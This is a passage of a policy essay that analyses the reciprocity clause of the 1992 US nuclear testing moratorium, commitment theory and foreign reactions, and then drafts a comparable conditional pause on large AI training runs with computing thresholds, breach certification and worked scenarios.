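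A second check makes an alarm much more reliable. If another method is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, an alarm from both is real about 81 per cent of the time, though requiring both alarms catches only 81 per cent of tests instead of 90. American officials and NORSAR agreed that a signal from a single station resembled an explosion, but because both had studied the same signal, their agreement added much less than a sample of radioactive gas would have.

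Subsection (f) requires no second check. On its wording, only a real test lifts the ban, so a false alarm has no legal effect. But officials learn of tests through alarms, and the law does not say who decides which alarms are real. In this example, a President who treated every alarm as a test would be wrong about two times in three. Even if the rival never tested, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, so a ban that ended at the first alarm would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.90^10).

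The opposite error is also possible. If India, Pakistan and North Korea had never tested, and the charge against China is true, the American ban would have ended on 22 June 2020. The public would have learned of this more than five years later, from a speech in Geneva, and neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR could confirm the charge. As things stand, the charge makes no difference under the statute, because on the more likely reading India's tests had already ended the ban in 1998. If Congress started a new ban in December 2025, a test in 2020 came too early to lift it.

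The text of the law did not protect against acting on a false alarm, but in 1997 the time needed to prepare an American test gave some protection. Experts took 11 weeks to conclude that the Russian tremor was not a nuclear test, while even a quick test conducted for political reasons takes at least six months to prepare. A country able to test within days of an alarm could have done so before finding its mistake.

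## Does writing a condition into law make a promise of restraint more believable?

When the United States promises to stop nuclear testing, its rivals have to judge whether the next President will keep the promise. The halts of 1958 to 1987 gave them little basis for this judgment, because each leader could reword or drop his own condition. In 1992 Congress wrote the condition into a statute, which a President cannot repeal alone. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s whether binding oneself in this way makes a promise more credible.

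### Commitment, audience costs and sunk costs

The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so has no reason to believe him when he refuses to pay more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more in total than he values the house. Once the seller sees this, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

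Schelling also gave the example of a law that limits what American negotiators may concede. If Congress will not meet in time to change the limits, foreign governments know that the negotiators cannot give way. The commitment must be visible to the other side and hard to undo. The buyer's bet fails if the seller can pay the third person to cancel it. Under the 1992 law, Congress was like the third person, because it could lift the ban whenever enough members wished.

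*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) applied similar reasoning to crises between states. A leader who backs down in public suffers "audience costs", political damage that grows as the confrontation goes on. In Fearon's model, the side that would suffer more from retreating is less likely to retreat. He suggested that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly because voters can punish a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can.

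Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, then separated two ways of making a signal costly. A leader ties his hands when he arranges things so that he will suffer later if he breaks his word. He sinks a cost when he bears it at once, whatever happens afterwards, for example by mobilising troops. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising can do both, because the state pays for it whether or not it fights, and it also improves the state's chances in a war and so makes it readier to fight.

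The 1992 law's nine-month halt was a sunk cost because it had no exceptions, so the United States gave up those months of testing whatever other countries did. The law also tied the President's hands after September 1996, because he could not test unless another country tested or Congress passed a new law.

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that open debate in a legislature gives international commitments credibility, though many people assume that dictators have the advantage in foreign policy because they can decide without consulting anyone. In *The President and International Commitments* (2003), she argued that Presidents sometimes seek the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs, when they could make an executive agreement without it, because the effort shows other governments that they intend to comply.

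That explanation does not fit the 1992 law well, because Bush had not chosen the law and openly disliked it. His signature was not evidence of whether he wanted to stop testing. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between a commitment, which changes what a state will do later, and a signal, which reveals what it already wants. The law was a commitment that others imposed on Bush, and it also signalled that a large majority of senators wanted testing to end.

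Critics of audience-cost theory have searched crises since 1945 for leaders who were bound by audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders tend to avoid threats so clear that they could not back out of them. Voters care more about the policy itself than about whether a leader keeps his word, and they care about national honour even when he has made no explicit threat. Authoritarian governments do not seem to interpret threats from democracies as the theory expects. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether democracies keep their international commitments better than other states do.

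### The promise and the threat

The reciprocity clause contains both a promise ("we stop while you stop") and a threat ("we may resume if you do not"). The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a promise burdens its maker when it works, because the maker then has to deliver, while a threat does so when it fails, because the maker then has to carry it out or back down. Under the clause, the United States had to do without tests if every other country refrained. If one country tested, it had to choose between the diplomatic damage of testing and the embarrassment of doing nothing.

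The law backed the promise not to test much more strongly than the threat to resume testing. It prohibited American tests while other countries refrained, but if one of them tested, it permitted the United States to test without requiring it to. In Fearon's terms, the clause tied the President's hands only until another country tested.

Some things that make the promise of restraint more credible also weaken the threat to resume testing if another country tests. As experienced staff left the Nevada test site, the United States became less able to resume testing on short notice. This would reassure a government that feared renewed American tests, but a government that wanted to conduct its own would have less reason to worry about the American response.

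### A worked example

Suppose two states choose in each round whether to halt or to test. The table gives invented payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | Rival halts | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States tests** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each state does better by testing, which gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other halts and 1 instead of 0 if the other tests. Both therefore test and get 1, although each would get 3 if both halted.

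Repetition can change this. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to the next round, so that at *w* = 0.9 a benefit one round away is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Suppose that each state answers any breach by testing in every later round. A rival that always halts gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A rival that breaks the halt gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

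By breaching, the rival gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. Halting is at least as good as testing if 1 ≤ 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be at least 1/3, so even a fairly impatient government would refrain from testing.

This result depends on the United States being certain to respond, but the 1992 law only permitted a response. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the United States will resume testing for good after a breach. If the United States does not resume, the rival goes on testing alone and gets 4 in every round. Halting now is worthwhile for the rival only if *q* × *w* is at least 1/3. A rival with a weight *w* of 0.9 must therefore think an American response at least 37 per cent likely. If it puts the chance below one in three, it will test however much it values the future.

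Delay and leniency also weaken the threat, as the next table shows.

| American response to a breach | Lowest weight at which the rival halts |
|---|---|
| Tests for good from the next round | 0.33 |
| Tests for one round, then both halt again | 0.50 |
| 50 per cent chance of testing for good from the next round | 0.67 |
| Tests for good, starting three rounds after the breach | 0.69 |
| Less than a one-in-three chance of testing for good | No weight is high enough |

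If a round lasts a year, a three-round delay equals 36 months, the upper end of the official American estimate of the time needed to prepare a test.

With these payoffs, permission to test could be enough to make the threat credible. Once the rival is testing, the United States gets 1 by testing and 0 by halting, so it would want to test too. An unconditional ban would have forbidden that response and reduced *q* to zero, unless the rival expected Congress to repeal the ban.

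Permission to respond is worth much less if an American test would lead third countries to test as well. Suppose that the United States therefore values halting alone at 2 instead of 0. It would then rather halt than respond, and a rival that knew this could test without fear of an American response. Only a law that required a response would make the threat credible. As Schelling saw, a government might want such a law because the more certain the response is, the less likely the government is to have to carry it out. But if the rival tested anyway, the law would force the United States to run a test that it considered harmful.

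### How firmly the law held

A President could end a pledge not to test with a press statement, as Eisenhower did in 1959, but to end the 1992 law he needed a majority in both houses or, after September 1996, a foreign test. The law outlasted the President who signed it and the Democratic majority that passed it. But the Senate rejected the Kyl–Reid repeal of 1996 by only eight votes, and would not have rejected it if five senators had switched sides. A foreign government could reasonably have treated the American promise as firm for a year or two and doubtful after that.

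The law constrained the United States most clearly in 1993, when most of the national security agencies wanted to test and the law's conditions made that difficult. It does not explain later American restraint. The ban probably lapsed in 1998, but the United States has not tested in the 28 years since, and by then its leaders had other reasons not to.

Foreign governments also had to understand the commitment, and news reports often described it inaccurately. In October 1992 the Japanese agency Kyodo reported that the nine-month halt would hold only if no other country tested during it, although the law contained no such condition. The report appears in JPRS's *Arms Control* (November 1992), an American government collection of foreign news. The Independent wrote that the 1996 ban would depend on no "nuclear power" resuming tests, which left out new nuclear states such as India. The Australian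 foreign minister, Gareth Evans, welcomed Clinton's July 1993 extension but called it "conditional and time limited", according to JPRS's *Proliferation Issues* (1993).

### What Moscow made of it

The best evidence that another government took the law into account comes from Russia. In May 1992, before Congress acted, The Christian Science Monitor's *Yeltsin's Ominous Move to Resume Nuclear Testing* reported a Russian official's claim that Yeltsin and Bush had reached an understanding that Russia would resume testing, two to four times a year. The claim came second-hand, through an international doctors' group that opposed nuclear weapons.

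On 13 October, 11 days after Bush signed the law, the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, told journalists that "it all depends on the U.S. side". He said Russia would not test if the United States joined the moratorium, but otherwise he would propose two or three explosions a year, starting no earlier than mid-1993. He spoke as if the American halt had not begun. A Russian lawmaker quoted in The Moscow Times' *Grachev Backs Nuclear Tests* expected Russia to extend its moratorium until at least June, and said what followed would depend on the United States and France.

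Yeltsin extended Russia's moratorium six days later. His decree, which JPRS translated, cited "the suspension of nuclear tests by France and the United States" and set a new end date of 1 July 1993, the day the American halt would expire. According to The Independent's *Yeltsin extends nuclear test ban*, he signed it to reciprocate American and French cuts in testing. The decree almost certainly referred to the American law, because it cited a suspension and matched the law's end date. The Chinese news agency Xinhua instead linked it to Bush's July policy, which had only limited American tests.

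Russian officials also noticed the tests that the law still allowed. The atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhaylov, said that the United States planned another 15 or 16 explosions after its moratorium and that Russia "could lag hopelessly behind". His ministry was preparing two or three tests for the second half of 1993 in case the Americans resumed. The 15 permitted tests, which had made the law easier for doubtful senators to accept, made the American promise less reassuring in Moscow.

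In 1993 Yeltsin warned the White House that Russia would test if the United States lifted the moratorium Congress had mandated, as Farley reported in *Time*. On 3 July he told an American envoy that Russia would not test until another state observing a moratorium resumed testing, according to JPRS's *Arms Control* (July 1993).

Moscow was therefore responding to the American halt, and at first to the dates in the law. None of these statements mentions the reciprocity clause or what the United States might do after a foreign test from October 1996. They show that the promise had some influence in Moscow but provide no evidence about the threat to resume testing.

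### Paris, London and Beijing

The law cannot explain why France stopped testing, because the French prime minister announced the halt to parliament on 8 April 1992, nearly six months before Bush signed the law, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 58200*, a written question with the government's reply. The government linked the halt to progress in disarmament, and the Soviet Union had announced its own halt six months earlier, according to the French atomic energy commission, CEA (2026). President François Mitterrand wrote to the leaders of the other four nuclear powers on the day of the French announcement to propose that they stop too.

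France responded to Clinton by extending its own moratorium on 4 July 1993, a day after he extended the American one. But its defence minister, François Léotard, said on 12 July that "formally, nothing is ruled out" for that year, and that it would be regrettable if France made itself dependent on any other country. French weapons experts wanted at least two tests of a new submarine warhead, the TN-75. France resumed testing in 1995, even though the United States had not.

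The law closed the Nevada site to Britain, so Britain did not need persuading. The British government still rejected a moratorium of its own in October 1992, a week after Yeltsin publicly asked for one.

China knew about the law, as Xinhua reported the Senate's vote for a test ban in September 1992 (JPRS 1992), but Chinese officials gave no sign that the law affected their plans. In June 1993, Chen Xueyin, of a Beijing physics institute, said that a test ban was "not the most urgent problem" and must not be a tactic for limiting other countries (JPRS 1993). When Clinton extended the moratorium that July, China's foreign ministry repeated that it wanted a test ban as part of complete nuclear disarmament, and that China had tested less than any other nuclear power.

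China may have been impossible to deter because each test was worth more to it while its weapons work was unfinished. If testing alone in the first round of the example were worth 8 instead of 4, the rival would need a weight of at least 0.71 to halt, even if the American response were certain and immediate. Schelling observed that threatening someone who has already committed himself cannot stop him and only makes the damage to both sides certain.

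### Was the threat empty?

The United States did not resume testing after China's test in 1993 or after the Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998. Only the 1998 tests fell under the clause, because the condition China broke in 1993 was one Clinton had set himself.

On one reading, the threat was empty. China tested six more times after October 1993, and India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Audience-cost theory predicts that Clinton would suffer politically for not carrying out his warning in 1993, but accounts of that autumn mention no such damage. Critics of the theory have a good explanation, which is that many members of Congress had asked him to extend the moratorium and cared more about the halt than about his consistency. Any government watching in 1993 therefore had reason to doubt the American threat three years before the clause took effect.

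On the other reading, the United States preserved a wider halt by not testing in response to China's test. Yeltsin had promised to refrain until another state observing a moratorium tested, and China was not observing one. His foreign ministry had said that Chinese policy would not end the Russian moratorium. The day after China's test, Mitterrand said that France would hold off for the time being but would resume testing if countries other than China did, according to The Independent's *France holds off* (1993). An American test would have met both the Russian and the French conditions for resuming.

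The same danger remained in 1995, when The Moscow Times' *An End to Nuclear Tests* reported that many analysts expected Russia to test if the United States did. The prospect of a treaty also made it easier to let China's test pass. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* argues that a state may back down despite a large penalty for doing so if it expects the peace that follows to last.

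The evidence for the second reading is stronger for 1993, because Russia and France had stated their conditions publicly. That reading also helps explain why the threat was empty, since the United States could not punish China by testing without releasing Russia and France, whose restraint it valued more. In the example, this is the case where halting alone is worth 2 and permission to respond has no deterrent effect.

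A mandatory response might not have worked in 1998 either. Another American law required economic sanctions against India after its tests, and Pakistan tested two weeks later even though it faced the same penalty. Both governments were mainly concerned with their neighbours.

Former energy secretary Moniz (2022) gives the law more credit in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, saying that it set a precedent that prompted other countries to stop testing. Russia and France had stopped before Congress acted, though the law did contribute to Yeltsin's October 1992 decision to extend the Russian halt.

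He also notes that only North Korea has tested since 1998. The American threat might have contributed to that record, but Russia, China, France and Britain all signed the test ban treaty just before the clause took effect, so it is impossible to tell from their conduct since then whether the treaty or the threat restrained them. There is some evidence that Moscow took the American halt into account, but little or none that Moscow, Paris or Beijing considered the reciprocity clause.

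## What would a law that pauses AI on condition of a rival's restraint need to say?

None of the bills before Congress in December 2026 that would restrain advanced AI appears to contain a reciprocity clause. Under these bills, Congress or a regulator could relax the restrictions on American AI, but a rival's breach would not end them. The heads of AI companies talk about conditional restraint more often, and some have said they would slow down if others did.

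The bills mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. A company makes one in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its performance. Lawmakers usually measure a run's size by its computing, the total number of arithmetic operations.

### What Congress has before it

The bill closest in form to the 1992 law is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. A House version followed on 24 June, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Senate bill would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centres, which house the chips that companies use to train and run models. Work could restart only after Congress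 had both expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws that required federal approval of AI products, shared the economic gains with workers and protected nearby communities. Companies could keep running existing centres and training models on the chips they already had.

One section of the bill does depend on other countries' laws. It would forbid exporting chips for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill asks Congress to pass. That includes China, as *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* notes. The section gives foreign governments a reason to pass laws, but it does not reward restraint itself. A country that stopped all AI training could still lose access to American chips if it had no law on union jobs at data centres. A country could also pass comparable laws, buy the chips and keep training.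 American construction would stay frozen in both cases.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to the summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would seek international agreements, but the summary mentions no exception for a foreign breach. The RESTRAIN Act of 2025 would treat nuclear tests the same way.

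Three other bills would regulate frontier models without a general pause. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and describes no condition in any of them that depends on foreign conduct.

| Bill | American restraint | Who could relax it | Effect of a rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | No new or upgraded AI data centres | Congress, by passing new laws | None on the pause; chip exports depend on foreign laws |
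| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause in advanced development | The pause ends once a new agency has working rules | None described |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety standards and possible limits on growth in capabilities | A regulator in the Commerce Department | None described |
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | None described |
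| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government power to block dangerous models | A regulator in the Commerce Department | None described |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much the company puts into developing them.

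CAISI could use this power to reciprocate informally, keeping the limits tight while China held back and loosening them if it did not. But China would have no stated rule to rely on, and CAISI could change its mind as freely as Eisenhower did between 1958 and 1959.

The executive branch has its own system for reviewing new models. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models, but the Commerce Department soon used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its best models for some weeks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice and points out that the administration has not published the framework behind it. An unpublished rule is a poor basis for reciprocity because a foreign government cannot match a restraint whose terms it has not seen.

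China's government has called for international cooperation on AI, notably in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The plan proposes common standards and wider access to the technology but does not offer to halt development if the United States does.

### Offers to slow down

The Senate's data centre bill records two conditional offers among its findings. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research,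 according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

If every developer waits for the others to stop first, nobody stops. The 1992 law avoided this problem by starting with nine months without tests, whatever other countries did, and Yeltsin then extended Russia's halt to the same end date. An AI pause could start the same way. A law would also immediately meet part of Hassabis's condition, because it would bind all American companies.

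Such offers are easy to make. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can consistently favour a worldwide slowdown and oppose rules that bind only Americans. Still, Beijing would probably learn more from the laws American companies lobby for than from their leaders' interviews about what those companies would accept.

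Companies that tried to pause together would also risk breaking competition law. In September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety.

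A statute would remove most of this difficulty, since companies that stop because Congress orders them to have made no agreement with one another. Congress could also protect some kinds of conversation between companies. A bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July would let developers share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, though it is meant to counter attacks, not to slow development.

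### How far the comparison with nuclear testing holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how states checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. His argument depends on frontier training needing thousands of highly specialised chips, which inspectors could examine.

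Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and tracks chips to enforce the ban. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist and that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective.

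In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set aside military uses of AI and reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. For AI accidents, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. The harm from an unsafe reactor falls mostly on the country that built it, so each government has its own reasons to insist on safety, and countries don't race to build unsafe reactors.

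If they are right, a country has little reason to make its AI rules depend on a rival's. A reciprocity clause makes sense only if restraint gives the rival an advantage, or if one country's AI could endanger everyone. People who want a pause generally believe at least one of these.

A nuclear test takes place at a known moment, but an AI training run can last for months, and the developer can interrupt it or build on an older model. Congress would therefore have to define which part of a continuous process the law forbids.

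Training runs are also harder to detect than nuclear tests. Outsiders can observe a large data centre's buildings, cooling and electricity use. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and outsiders have no signal like a test's seismic wave to tell them which is happening. Sales records don't reliably show where the chips are. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress were questioning the head of Nvidia, the main American chip designer, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed.

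In 1992 Congress could stop all American nuclear tests by refusing to fund them, because only the government carried them out. Companies pay for their own AI training, so a law pausing it has to ban the training, penalise violations and authorise inspections. The Sanders data centre bill would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and would require the department to publish each centre's energy use every three months. The figures are meant for the American public, but they would also help foreign governments check whether the United States was keeping its word.

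AI companies could also resume much faster than the Nevada test site could. They could probably restart a training run within days, because their chips would have stayed in use serving customers. A nuclear test took months to prepare, which gave some protection against false alarms like the one in 1997. A mistaken resumption is therefore much more likely with AI, unless the law imposes a delay.

The United States stopped testing after more than 1,000 explosions, and the results remain useful because the physics of plutonium hasn't changed since 1992. An AI leader that paused would keep its existing models, but its lead would be less secure. Rivals can hire its staff, read its published research, or "distil" its models by training their own on the answers those models give. They could do much of this without very large training runs, so the leader might lose ground even if everyone obeyed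 a limit on them.

The leader would also lack a good equivalent of stockpile stewardship. Stewardship keeps ageing warheads working, but a stored AI model doesn't age. A company loses progress during a pause, and small experiments may let it make too much progress for the pause to work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Researchers can develop many such improvements in small experiments. A law that allowed these experiments might slow AI much less than the test ban slowed weapon design, while a law that banned them would be almost impossible to verify abroad.

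### Why a computing threshold is hard to set

The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward this limit as well as the original run, so a developer could not avoid coverage by stopping just short of it and finishing the model afterwards.

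Kaplan's post suggests that a pause at this level would have stopped little. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the bill does, it could have trained those models legally during the pause. He also wrote that public estimates of how much computing Anthropic used for training had typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company that releases its models to the public, they will probably do worse with a secret training run in China.

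A lower threshold would cover more models but make breaches easier to hide. The next table assumes a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. These are round figures for illustration, and newer chips need less power for the same work.

| Threshold, in operations | Chips needed to reach it in 96 days | Power |
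|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 30,000 | 42 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,000 | 4.2 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 300 | 0.4 megawatts |

A site that draws 42 megawatts is hard to hide, but one that draws 0.4 megawatts could fit inside an ordinary office building. A ban on all nuclear explosions has a similar problem, because it covers tests too small for instruments to detect. A developer can also lower a site's power draw by using a third as many chips for three times as long, or by dividing a run among several sites.

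The right threshold will fall over time as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two. That last run would need only about 80 of the same assumed chips for three months. A limit on computing might therefore be checkable for a year or two and then lose most of its value, unless the pause slowed the improvement in methods.

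Congress could use other measures. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers depend on money, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). In the July version, a "large" developer has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The SAFE draft would let CAISI set limits on capabilities, which evaluators working inside the companies could test. Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their research is done by AI without human review.

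These measures suit American companies, whose records and models the government can inspect. They would work badly as a trigger for ending the pause, because American officials cannot audit a rival's accounts or test a model it keeps secret. The law could limit capabilities at home and watch for large training runs abroad, but then a rival could reach a forbidden capability with a small run without ending the American pause.

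### A new version of subsection (f)

The simplest AI version of the 1992 clause would ban American training runs above a threshold after a set date, and would lift the ban if a foreign state conducted such a run after that date. The version below changes most of the choices Congress made in 1992. Its dates and numbers are only examples.

1. From 1 March 2027, no one in the United States may start or continue a training run that takes a model above 10^25 operations in total, counting all later training.
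2. Companies may still run existing models, test their safety and train below the limit.
3. The pause depends on restraint by China. Congress may add other states by law, and only their runs after that law takes effect count.
4. A breach occurs if the Chinese state, or a company based in China, conducts such a run anywhere after 1 March 2027. It also occurs if China fails to stop someone else's run on its territory within 60 days of an American request.
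5. If CAISI or an intelligence agency reports a suspected breach, the President must certify within 60 days whether one occurred. A finding of breach needs two independent kinds of evidence.
6. If the President finds no breach or misses the deadline, both houses must vote within 30 days on a joint resolution to suspend the pause for a year.
7. Thirty days after either a finding of breach or the enactment of that resolution, CAISI may license American runs for one year. No run may exceed the lowest credible estimate of the size of the Chinese one. State laws against such runs give way for that year.
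8. The pause then returns, unless the President certifies that the breach is continuing or that a new one has occurred.
9. The President must seek a treaty with the same limits by 31 December 2028. The pause does not end on that date.

The ban should start soon after the law passes and cover training runs already under way. France and China carried out their last nuclear tests before the 1996 test ban treaty, and AI developers would likewise have reason to finish training before a ban began. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, which is long enough to train several generations of models.

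Naming only China prevents a third country from ending the pause the way India probably ended the test ban in 1998. Item 4 also covers companies because private firms do much of the world's AI development, and subsection (f) applies only to what "a foreign state" does.

Certification matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests because an AI law would bind companies. If a breach lifted the ban automatically, a company could decide for itself that China had broken the pause first, restart training, and defend that decision in court. A judge would then have to decide what a Chinese data centre had been computing, perhaps using secret intelligence. Under item 5, the ban instead stays in force until the President signs a finding.

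American companies would also gain from a finding of breach, because it would let them train again. That gives them a motive to promote weak evidence, which is one reason to require two kinds of evidence, such as power readings and an account from someone inside the project. The same motive makes the threat to resume more believable than it was in 1992, when permission to test meant little because the government did not want to test. Companies competing for customers would almost certainly use permission to train.

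Item 6 only partly fixes the weakness of relying on certification, because a President who wanted to keep the pause could find no breach and then veto the joint resolution. A forced vote, which the 1992 law did not provide for, would at least make members of Congress take a public position on the evidence.

Items 7 and 8 limit the size and length of the response, whereas subsection (f) removed the American ban completely after one foreign test. Matching the other side could still lead to escalation if both governments overestimate. Suppose each government thinks the other's last run was twice its true size and responds with a run as large as its estimate. After five such responses, a run of 10^25 operations has grown to 3.2 × 10^26. Using the lowest credible estimate makes this less likely, though China might not do the same.

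The rule on state laws has no counterpart in 1992, when Nevada could not have forbidden federal tests. In December 2026 California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Several leading AI companies are based there. If a Chinese breach lifted only the federal pause, a state moratorium could keep much of the industry from responding, and China would know it. The federal bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, so a reciprocity clause added to one of them would have to exempt state moratoriums from that protection.

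Item 2 allows safety work but no quota of large runs. The tests permitted in 1992 helped win votes in the Senate but worried Moscow. Congress might still need a quota. If so, it should tie each run to a stated safety purpose, as the 1992 law did with tests. Like subsection (f), the redraft has no emergency exception, and a successor to Jon Kyl would surely object to that.

The treaty date in item 9 gives officials something to plan around, as 30 September 1996 did. If the pause ended on that date, China could delay the talks until it expired. But a pause with no end date could last for decades if the talks fail, so the choice depends on which outcome Congress fears more.

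### Three breaches

Suppose first that China openly announces a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the limit. Under the simple version of the clause, the American pause ends immediately and permanently, with no limit on the size of American runs, but only if the Chinese state, rather than a private company, conducted the run. Under the redraft, the President has 60 days to certify, and American runs of up to 5 × 10^25 operations can begin 30 days later.

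If the United States had enough chips to complete a run in 96 days, its answer would be ready about six months after the announcement, and China would hold an advantage until then. Whether Congress should accept this drawback of a waiting period depends on how much damage a rival could do with a six-month lead. If China admitted the breach, the President could certify it in a day, which would shorten the gap to about four months.

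Disputed cases are likely to be more common. For example, satellites might show a Chinese data centre drawing 42 megawatts for three months, while China says it was serving customers. On the assumptions in the table, the site could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in that time, or no training run at all. The simple version of the law doesn't specify whether the pause would still apply. A President who wanted to resume could declare it over, and a company might resume without waiting for him to do so.

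Under the redraft, the power readings count as only one kind of evidence, and the President needs another kind to find a breach. The pause stays in force unless Congress suspends it despite his finding. If China did train the model, it has broken the pause without consequence, perhaps for years. Congress could require only one kind of evidence, but that would lead to more false alarms. On-site inspections could settle such a case, which is the strongest reason to seek a treaty while the pause lasts.

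In the third case, China complies but a state laboratory in another country, say France, trains a model above the limit. Under the simple version, the American pause would end anyway, and China would have little reason to keep complying.

Under the redraft, the French run has no legal effect. The United States and China would both still be holding back, and would share an interest in persuading France to stop, if necessary by withholding chips. But if France carried on and caught up, pressure to abandon the pause would grow in both countries. Congress could add France to the list, though under item 3 only runs after its listing would count. This would give France a chance to stop before it triggered the clause, and would avoid the doubt that arose when Congress re-enacted the nuclear clause with its old date. A Chinese company that rented a French data centre to evade the limit would get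 no such chance, because item 4 covers its runs anywhere in the world.
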